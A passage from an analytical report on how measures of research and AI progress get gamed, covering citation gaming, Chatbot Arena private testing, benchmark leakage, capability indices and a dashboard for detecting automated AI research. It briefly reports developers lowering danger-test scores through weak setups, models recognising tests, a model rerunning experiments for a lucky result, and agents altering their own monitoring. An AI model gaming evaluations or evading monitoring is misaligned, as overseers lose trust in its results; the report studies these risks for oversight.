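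Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national totals. They calculated the share of citations to a country's papers that come from the same country,

I = S/C × 100,

where C is all citations to the country's papers and S is the number from papers with at least one author in that country. This also catches groups of colleagues who agree to cite one another, which a count of individual self-citations would miss.

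| Rise in I, in percentage points | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| Average of the 11 countries compared | 1.24 | 3.98 |

Nobody can tell from these totals whether a particular citation was honest, so Baccini and colleagues try to rule out other explanations for the rise. Working with foreigners raises the figure, but Italians had not started to do so unusually often. Scientists also cite their compatriots more when they move into narrower subjects, but Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields, and nearly all of them are unlikely to have narrowed at once. Baccini and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from Seeber and colleagues, who found in four fields that scientists who needed to pass the thresholds cited themselves significantly more after 2010.

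*The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* (2019) rejects this account and credits the assessments with improving Italian research. It found no significant problem among the roughly 2,000 Italians on a list of the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists. But scientists cited that widely easily beat a median, so they are the least likely to show gaming. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* later found that Italy was still the only one of these countries with an anomalous trend. Strategic citing is probably the main explanation.

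### Did Australian scientists write worse papers?

In the mid-1990s Australia began distributing some university funding by a formula that counted publications, with little regard for their quality. Many universities passed the reward on to departments or even to individuals. Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index rose by about 25 per cent over a decade. In work published in 2003, Linda Butler found that the increase was largest in low-impact journals and that the average impact of Australian papers had fallen. In *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, she called the reaction "entirely predictable", and other writers often use the Australian case as the standard example of a badly designed incentive.

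In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia had increased both its share of output and the quality of its research. Even when they reconstructed Butler's data, they could hardly find the decline.

According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that universities knew the formula was coming and had changed their behaviour before it took effect. If so, a comparison that starts on the official date puts some of the response into the "before" period. Butler also pointed out that Australians had published more in high-impact journals too, though the increase was slower than in other journals.

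That last point means an average can fall while nothing gets worse. Suppose a country publishes 50 papers in good journals, with 10 citations each, and 50 in weak ones, with 2 each. The average is 6 citations per paper. If it later publishes 60 papers in good journals and 100 in weak ones, with the same citations per paper in each group, the average falls to 5, even though there are more good papers and total citations have risen from 600 to 800. Whether the extra weak papers did any harm depends on what their authors would otherwise have been doing, and citation counts don't measure that.

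Norway tried to avoid the problem by giving more points for publications in better outlets. Abramo and colleagues report that output rose there, average impact stayed the same, and scientists did not move to the weakest journals. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) denies that the evidence shows Norway's system worked better than Australia's. Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the formulas because other things were changing at the same time, as *Science of science* (2022) notes. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, asks how specialists could draw such different conclusions about one country. The safest reading is that paying for papers produced more of them, and that nobody has settled what happened to their quality.

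### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers care about scores even without a government formula, because customers and investors read them. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of contests.

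*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the three months leading up to the release of Meta's Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested 10. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

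This raises scores even if the versions are all equally good, because every score contains some luck. If N versions have the same true score and the random error has a standard deviation of σ, the best of them will on average score above the truth by about

- 0.6σ for 2 versions
- 1.5σ for 10 versions
- 2.0σ for 27 versions.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the Arena without telling its organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The error margins were about 20 points each way, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. A company that tested 27 identical copies and kept the highest score could therefore expect to gain about 20 points from luck alone.

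Real versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the best one also gets a somewhat better model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The lead authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that voters saw one of them less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless of who ran it.

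The Arena's operators replied that they publish the score of the model a company releases, and that choosing one's best model is not bias. This is a fair answer for the part of the gain that comes from quality, but not for the part that comes from luck, unless the Arena restarts the count with fresh votes after the choice. It also fails if the company releases a different version. The Llama 4 entry that reached second place in April 2025 was a special version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower.

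Private testing also gave companies data. Every contest shows a developer what Arena visitors ask, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a model with different amounts of it and tested the model on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. The model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mixture. It improved little on other tasks. This is diverted effort, and it is better evidence than anything in the Australian dispute because the experimenters controlled the training.

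### Leaked questions

A developer can raise a score without meaning to. Benchmark questions and answers circulate on the internet, where developers collect training data, so a model may have seen the test before taking it. If a model can really solve a share a of the questions, and has memorised a share m of them at random, its score will be

m + (1 − m) × a.

A model that can solve 60 per cent of a test's questions and has memorised leaked answers to 20 per cent, spread evenly across those it can and can't solve, will score 68 per cent. The same leak adds only 2 points to the score of a model that can solve 90 per cent. Leaks therefore raise weak models' scores most, which makes the gap between weak and strong models look too small.

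In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time scored nearly the same on both. Leakage had inflated some scores, but it explained little of the progress at the frontier. Leakage may matter more for long tasks, which are so few that a handful of leaked ones could change a model's time horizon a lot.

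Models also increasingly show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, so even a test with no leaked questions may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

### When a low score pays

Nearly everyone in these cases wanted a higher figure. An AI developer also wants a high score when selling a model, but may want a low one when a high score would mean extra safeguards or a delayed release. It can get a low score without falsifying anything, because scores depend heavily on the setup, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. For example, a company could spend months on the setup for the tests it advertises and an afternoon on the setup for its danger tests, then report both results truthfully.

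A natural way to look for this would be to check whether scores bunch just below the threshold. If a rule applied to models that scored above 50, an investigator would look for an unusually large number of models at 48 and 49. But Chen and colleagues could see the spikes because they had about 300,000 tax returns a year. A handful of developers with a few models each would produce too few scores to show a pattern, so investigators would have to examine how each company ran its tests.

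Opposing incentives can also keep a figure accurate. A Chinese firm could have under-reported its sales to raise its ratio of R&D to sales, or over-reported them to reach a size group with a lower threshold. Chen and colleagues found no sign of either. They suggest that business partners' tax invoices made false sales figures risky, and that managers did not want to report low sales because they were judged on sales. AI developers can currently use different tests for their advertising and their safety reports. A developer that had to use the same test runs for both could not easily make the result higher for customers and lower for regulators.

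### Remedies

Using several measures is a popular remedy for gaming, but it doesn't help if one trick moves enough of them, as happened in Italy. Candidates there faced three indicators but needed to satisfy only two, and two of the three rise with every well-placed self-citation. Baccini and colleagues think this gaming disproves the theory that nobody can game every measure. But the case provides little evidence about measures that are hard to move together, such as a benchmark score and the number of real software flaws a model has found.

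Removing the loophole is often simpler. Italy could have excluded self-citations from its counts, as even *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* recommends. Colleagues could still have cited one another, so this would have fixed only part of the problem.

Secret tests deal with leaked questions, and Scale AI's new arithmetic problems are good evidence that such tests can reveal a leak. Secret tests do less against diverted effort, because a developer can prepare a model for the general style of a test without seeing its questions. They also require people to trust whoever keeps the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about the risks of evaluation by organisations that hide part of the process. Scale AI, for instance, has sold training data to the developers whose models it ranks.

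A secret test doesn't stay secret for long if developers run it on their own computers, so testers also replace the questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, keeps adding recently published problems and records their dates. Some models did clearly worse on problems published after their training data ended, as we would expect if older problems had leaked into that data. Once the questions change, scores from different years are no longer comparable, but testers can reduce this problem by running the old and new questions on the same models for at least one round.

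Selective reporting needs a different remedy, which is to publish everything. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Nobody had tested this on a leaderboard when they proposed it, but medicine has tried something similar. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin examined large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 57 per cent found a benefit, compared with 8 per cent of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials and say in advance what they would measure. Other changes may have contributed, but a fall that large suggests registration prevented a great deal of selective reporting.

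The evidence on audits is mostly theoretical. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit for extra R&D. If no firm relabelled, the credit would cost far less per unit of real research. If firms relabelled 24 per cent under both schemes, InnoCom would be cheaper, and the two would cost the same if relabelling under the credit were about 14 per cent. They expect more relabelling under a credit because inspectors would have to check every firm that claims it, whereas under InnoCom they check only firms that apply for a special status. This is encouraging for AI, where inspectors would have only a few companies to check, but the result comes from a simulation.

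You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a simple model of how much checking is enough. It describes journals and conferences, but the arithmetic fits any score that people sometimes verify. Suppose reviewers check the truth of a paper with probability q and otherwise judge by appearances. The correlation between scores and true quality is then

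ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the errors in judging by appearances, divided by the variance of true quality. If r is 4, the correlation is 1 when reviewers check everything, 0.71 when they check half and 0.49 when they check a tenth.

In the model by You et al., authors divide their effort between doing good work and making it look good. The less reviewers check, the more authors gain from working on appearances, until at some point they gain nothing from good work. That point doesn't depend on how accurate the scores have been so far. You et al. have no data showing that this happens, but the model is a reason not to rely too much on a measure's past record. METR's time horizon gained its reputation when no company's release date depended on it. If governments start using it to decide release dates, they will need to check more of the results than anyone does now.

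## One index or many: combining indicators into a dashboard

Relying on one measure is risky when companies have a reason to change it, so most monitoring schemes use several. A composite index merges them into a single number, while a dashboard shows them side by side. The European Union has used a composite index to rank its members on innovation for more than twenty years, and Epoch AI and Anthropic now use similar indices to track AI progress.

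Kozłowski (2015), in *Innovation indices*, traces the dispute over composite indices back to Babson's Composite Plot, an index of American business conditions first published before the First World War. Its critics thought analysts should study a few well-chosen series instead. Its defenders replied that one index was far easier to interpret than many series moving in different directions.

### Building the European Innovation Scoreboard

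The European Commission has published the European Innovation Scoreboard since 2001, for some years under the name Innovation Union Scoreboard. Its compilers calculate the headline index in four steps:

1. They select indicators, 32 in recent editions, such as new doctoral graduates, business spending on R&D and patent applications.
2. They normalise each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, using (x − min) / (max − min), where x is a country's figure and min and max are the lowest and highest figures in the data.
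3. They give every indicator the same weight.
4. They add up the results, take the average and compare it with the EU's.

The choice of weights can decide who comes first. Suppose country A scores 80 for research spending and 40 for new products, while country B scores 50 and 65:

| Weight on spending | Weight on new products | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 57.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 52 | 60.5 |

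A leads whenever spending has a weight above about 0.45, so changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the ranking. Few people could explain why one of those weights is better than the other. Hariolf Grupp and Torben Schubert showed in 2010 that countries' ranks in real innovation data also depend heavily on the weights, and argued for looking at the separate dimensions as well.

Equal weights don't remove the problem, because the normalisation also affects how much each indicator counts. If countries spend between 1 and 4 per cent of GDP on R&D, a country at 3 per cent scores 0.33 more than one at 2 per cent. If a country that spends 6 per cent joins the index, the same gap adds only 0.20. R&D spending then matters less in the comparison between the first two countries, even though its official weight hasn't changed.

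Charles Edquist and colleagues made the more basic objection in 2018 that the scoreboard adds inputs to outputs. Suppose one country scores 90 for inputs and 50 for outputs, and another scores 40 and 60. The first has the higher average, 70 compared with 50, although it produces less output from more input. When Edquist and colleagues compared outputs with inputs instead, Sweden fell from the top of the official ranking to the lower half of theirs.

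The usual defence is that the scoreboard measures the strength of a country's whole innovation system, not its efficiency, and that readers can look up every indicator separately. This is reasonable, and a measure of efficiency can mislead too, because a country that does hardly any research can look efficient after a few lucky results. But the defence would not work for an index of AI danger that added training compute to test scores. If a developer matched an existing model's abilities with a tenth of the compute, the new model would score lower, even though many more people could afford to copy it.

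Agreement between composite indices is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kozłowski counts about 150 innovation indices that appeared within a decade. Correlations between the well-known ones in Kozłowski's comparison range from 0.47 to 0.96, with more than half above 0.8. These indices also correlate strongly with GDP per person, so a country may do well on five of them simply because it is rich.

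### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI avoids choosing weights by hand. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its index, which estimates how capable the models are and how difficult the benchmarks are at the same time. Schools use similar statistics to compare pupils who sat different exams. The equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

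where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
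| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capability.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

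| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | not tested |
| Middle model | 80% | 20% |
| New model | not tested | 70% |

Solving the equation for C − D gives the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(score / (1 − score)). On benchmark 1, the middle model is 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.2 units ahead of the old one. The same calculation on benchmark 2 puts the new model 2.2 units ahead of the middle one, so the new model is about 4.5 units ahead of the old one.

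This is also why the index can outlast any one benchmark. The new model would score about 97 per cent on benchmark 1, too close to the maximum to distinguish it clearly from a better model. But benchmark 1 still measures the older models, benchmark 2 measures the newer ones, and the middle model connects them. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

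The chain can only grow if someone keeps writing harder tests. When Anthropic built its own version of the index in 2026, most of the benchmarks were below the level of the company's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that model's score was quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

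Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It compares the index to an IQ test and says that only differences between models, or changes in the trend, are meaningful.

Old scores can also change when Epoch AI adds data or revises its method. In its figures up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in its later figures GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Neither gap is large compared with the margins of error, so neither ordering is good evidence of which model is better.

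### What one capability score leaves out

This index also has hidden weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would be much like doubling its weight. If benchmark designers write many mathematics tests because mathematics is easy to mark, mathematics will count for more in the index without anyone having decided that it should.

A single index can also misrepresent specialised models. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, than the equation predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. These differences are fairly small for general comparisons, but a regulator may care about only one of the abilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its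 field. A model that helped to design pathogens but was bad at everything else might look harmless on such an index.

Developers can also train for the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The gap between those models and the best closed ones may therefore be larger than the index shows. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some tests itself and using results from independent leaderboards.

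An index for a single danger avoids some of these faults. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to judge how large an advance Mythos Preview was in hacking. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. This index is much more relevant to a security agency than a general score, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can find the flaw in the first place, which an attacker also needs to do.

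### How much did progress speed up?

A regulator might use an index to detect an acceleration, which could be a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The usual method is to divide the history into two periods, fit a straight line to each and compare the slopes. The answer depends on where the analyst puts the break and which models each line includes:

| Version of the index | Comparison | Speed-up |
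|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Before and after April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| Epoch AI, figures to December 2025 | Before and after April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| Epoch AI, figures from 2026 | Models that reason at length and models that don't | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic | Before and after Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic | Before and after Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |

The public versions show fairly consistently that something changed in 2024, around the time developers began to train models to reason. METR's time horizon also accelerated that year, though Epoch AI estimates the acceleration at only 40 per cent and dates it to October. The two measures are not independent, because both rely on tests that a computer can mark, and progress on such tests may have been unusually fast.

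Anthropic's two results use the same models and scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind them. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slopes are nearly identical, but the late ones differ because only Mythos Preview comes after Opus 4.6, and it came out two months later. If Anthropic had announced the same model after four months instead of two, the slope after Opus 4.6 would have been about half as steep.

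Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. That seems the best reading of those few months. A regulator who had acted on the 4.28 alone would have been reacting to a single model.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When the speed of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when progress was steady, it still gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. If one check in ten coincided with a real doubling and the method caught 90 per cent of those, 1,000 checks would produce 90 true alarms and 342 false ones, so only about a fifth of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method, along with other evidence, to decide what to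 investigate.

Even when an acceleration is real, its cause has to be established separately. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the speed of the company's progress. It interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped much. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that the new model had made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details because they would reveal its research.

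Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. A jump in a new model's score reflects the help its developers had from older models. If Mythos Preview itself sped up research, the effect would show only in later models.

### What a dashboard keeps visible

Anthropic's other evidence about Mythos Preview was mixed. The model passed two of the three tests whose pass mark represented about 40 hours of skilled human work. But only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. Staff said it was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks and at checking its own work. In one case it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement.

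Converting all this into scores and averaging them would hide the most useful finding, that the model was very good at well-defined tasks and much worse at deciding what to do. A dashboard would show the high test results next to the low survey results, and a reader would ask why they differ.

Averages are especially unsuitable for measuring danger because low scores offset high ones. If a model scores 95 for hacking and 10 for each of five other dangerous abilities, its average is about 24. A model that scores 30 for all six has a higher average, though it is probably much less dangerous.

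A dashboard's weakness is that people can pick the figure they like. A company that wants to release a model will point to a reassuring survey, while its critics will point to worrying test results. With an index, people at least have to settle the weights in advance. A dashboard needs a similar rule, written before the results come in, about which readings lead to which action.

The simplest rule is to act when any one indicator gives a warning, but false alarms then add up. Suppose there are six indicators, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given quarter and a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real danger. If they are independent:

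| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any one warning | 26% | 99.6% |
| Act on any two warnings | 3% | 96% |

The benefits of waiting for a second warning far outweigh the drawbacks here. Real indicators are less independent, so the advantage would be smaller. A sensible compromise is to investigate after one warning and take expensive measures after two. A single warning could still justify drastic action if it were severe enough, such as evidence that an AI agent had disabled its own monitoring.

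### Indicators that governments already use

Many governments have lists of AI indicators, but for purposes other than early warning. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) worked out how Brazil could track its strategy. They started with 56 indicators from a Brazilian research centre and looked for them in the strategies of 12 other countries. They then added useful indicators from the strategies that relied most on indicators, and ended up with 30 that Brazil could feasibly collect.

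The original list covers subjects such as the production of knowledge, training, jobs and the use of AI. Governments usually measure the first two with papers, patents and graduates, so the list largely applies the old science statistics to a new field. Such figures could show whether Brazil is training enough specialists, but they would show little about whether anyone has built a dangerous model. A patent on software that reads X-rays counts as much as one on software that finds security flaws, and a company that keeps its most capable model secret may publish nothing about it.

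The method would also tend to miss dangers, because Pelissari and colleagues judge an indicator's importance partly by how many countries use it. That makes sense for comparing progress, but the method will not yield an indicator for AI systems that escape their developers' control if no national strategy tracks them. However, they also compare the indicators with the themes of Brazil's strategy, which can reveal a theme that nobody measures.

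These lists could still help with preparedness. For instance, a government that wants to inspect AI companies needs to hire people who understand the models, and figures on graduates and jobs would show whether such people exist.

### A sample dashboard for automated AI research

A dashboard has to start from a specific danger and a decision that its figures might change. Suppose a government wants to know when AI can do AI research largely unaided, so it can ask a company to limit the internal use of a new model. Chan and colleagues suggest most of the measures below. The readings in the last column are only examples.

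| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Main bias | Reading that would change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks, including the choice of experiments | Outside testers | Each new model, before wide internal use | Easily marked tasks dominate | AI matches experts at choosing experiments as well as running them |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Company, with outside checks | Every quarter | Mixes the effects of AI, human ideas and larger experiments | The rate doubles and stays there for two quarters |
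| Share of R&D compute that goes to running AI agents | Audited job logs | Every month | Depends on how the company classifies jobs | The share doubles in six months while customers' use grows normally |
| Share of major research decisions in which staff adopted an AI recommendation almost unchanged | Form that staff complete when they approve a decision | Every month | Staff may understate AI's part | More than half |
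| Serious faults in AI-written code and analysis that reviewers missed | Second review of a random sample | Every month | Misses subtle faults | The rate rises while AI's output grows |
| Actions AI agents may take without human approval | Company rules, compared with logs | At every change | Written rules may differ from practice | Agents may start large training runs or alter their own monitoring |

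Only the tests are clearly leading indicators of automation itself. The other measures can still give warning of its effects, such as faster progress or weaker oversight.

The efficiency indicator would be very noisy if outsiders calculated it from public data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. A company could measure efficiency much better by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing them.

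The indicators are more useful together. If test results improve but agents don't use more compute or make more decisions, the company has an ability it isn't using yet, and a government still has time to ask for safeguards. If efficiency jumps while the agents' role stays the same, the most likely cause is a human discovery or a larger budget for experiments. If efficiency, the agents' share of compute and their role in decisions all increase together, AI is probably driving the progress.

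Chan and colleagues describe another worrying combination, in which AI becomes more involved in important decisions while more faults are found in its work. Each change might be harmless alone. Staff may rely more on AI because it has improved, and a company may find more faults because it has started looking harder. Together, the changes suggest that staff trust the AI more than it deserves.

A government would need to collect these figures for several months to see how much they normally vary before attaching consequences to any of them. Ordinary monthly variation may be enough to cross a threshold that sounds dramatic, for example when a company finishes a training run and its agents' share of compute rises for a few weeks.

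Five of the six indicators also come mainly from the company's own records. If the company labels agents' work as ordinary computing and leaves their recommendations off the approval forms, two rows of the dashboard will look reassuring because of how it keeps its records. Comparing the forms with the agents' logs would catch some of this, but only if an outsider can see both.

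## Who collects the figures, and who may see them

R&D statisticians also rely on companies' own records, because nobody outside a firm knows what its laboratory costs. The government requires firms to report these figures and keeps their answers confidential. Godin notes that governments have run regular surveys of this kind since the 1960s. AI companies have no such arrangement with governments, so outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to show them.

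### Compulsory questions, confidential answers

American companies that receive the government's business R&D survey must answer it by law, and British and Canadian firms have a similar duty. Germany has long relied on a voluntary survey, so compulsion isn't essential, but it helps get answers from the firms that least want to reply.

The US Census Bureau runs the American survey and may publish only totals that don't identify a firm. A Bureau employee who leaks a firm's answers can go to prison for up to five years. The law also forbids officials to use the answers to tax, regulate or prosecute the firm. This probably encourages honest answers as much as any penalty, because a manager has little to lose by giving the true figure. By contrast, in China's InnoCom programme, where R&D figures decided a firm's tax rate, about a quarter of the R&D spending that firms reported was other spending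 they had relabelled.

An AI warning system can't copy that rule in full, because a government needs to act on what a single company reports, perhaps by asking it to delay a model. A partial version might work, in which officials could use a report to order more tests but not to fine the company for what it disclosed. Similarly, pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

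### Differences in the footnotes

National experts, many of whom run their own countries' surveys, meet at the OECD to agree on the rules in the Frascati Manual. The OECD can't force a country to follow them, so its tables have many footnotes. The American total, for example, leaves out most spending on buildings and equipment. Japan used to count university teachers as full-time researchers, so the OECD published adjusted figures for those years.

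Godin argued in an essay on these footnotes that they hid how far national figures differed, since most readers look only at the table. Suppose country A reports R&D spending of 2.8 per cent of GDP, excluding buildings and equipment, and country B reports 2.9 per cent, including them. If those items make up a tenth of B's spending, B's comparable figure is 2.6 per cent, and A should rank first.

Statisticians reply, correctly, that the trends are still usable as long as each country keeps its method the same. This doesn't justify ranking the countries, though, and newspapers usually print rankings.

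AI companies have no comparable body to settle their definitions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies start developing standard ways to monitor AI R&D automation now, in formats they could share later if governments or rivals agree to coordinate. Starting early would help because a company can't easily sort last year's work into categories that didn't exist then.

### Series that depend on politics

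Even an established statistical series depends on continued funding. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a small agency inside the NSF, produces the American R&D figures. In 2025 the NSF lost a large part of its staff, and the White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut.

The government's education statistics agency, which collects the figures on degrees used in the American science indicators, fared much worse. Layoffs in March 2025 reduced its staff from about 100 to three. That August, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A government that wants AI indicators therefore has to protect the people who compile them from budget cuts and from punishment for unwelcome results.

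Missing a year of data is also a bigger problem in AI. R&D spending rarely changes much in a year, so a statistician can estimate a missing figure from the years on either side. But the time horizon of the best AI models grows about tenfold in a year, and an estimate made afterwards would come too late to serve as a warning.

### Three companies and one total

Confidential totals work well when thousands of firms contribute to them. Suppose a government instead publishes the total compute that three AI companies use for research:

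| Company | Research compute |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 10 |
| Published total | 100 |

Company B subtracts its own 30 from the total and learns that A and C together use 70. If B knows that C is small, it can conclude that A uses a little under 70, which is within 17 per cent of the true figure. If C has published its figure, B can work out A's exactly.

Statistical offices have rules against this. A common one bars publishing a total if the second-largest firm could use it to estimate the largest firm's figure to within a set percentage. With a limit of 20 per cent, the office could not publish the total of 100. It could publish a broad range instead, such as 50 to 150, but then compute might double while the total stayed within the range.

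Totals and averages also hide what a warning system is meant to detect. If two companies are progressing at their old pace and a third has sped up threefold, the average speed-up is about 1.7 times, and nobody can tell from that figure that one company is far ahead. Someone has to see the individual companies' figures, as METR did with many of Anthropic's in autumn 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

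On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a list from the assessment that also includes measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

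METR called this access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could nonetheless refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR was therefore checking the company's records of its tests, so it could have missed a badly run test.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. This let METR place models the company had never released on the same timeline as public ones.

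METR took no payment. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Most of the team backed the estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. The range of 1.3 to 3 times is very wide for planning. If a dangerous capability was 24 months away at the old pace, it is about 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice and 8 months at three times.

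The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so the second row better shows what the index can support. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index alone is good evidence that progress sped up,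 but only weak evidence that its pace doubled.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

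In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that doubling overall progress might require researchers to be about ten times as fast. This is close to the staff's own estimate in the poll, but the agreement may well be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and Redwood Research's equation gives a figure of only 5.3 times.

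METR also reported that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was still allowed to publish its main conclusions and to say when one depended on something it couldn't show. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

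This table is rather like the OECD's footnotes, but less useful. If readers know that the American total omits buildings, they can estimate the effect, but they can't tell whether a missing estimate of algorithmic progress was 1.5 or 5. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

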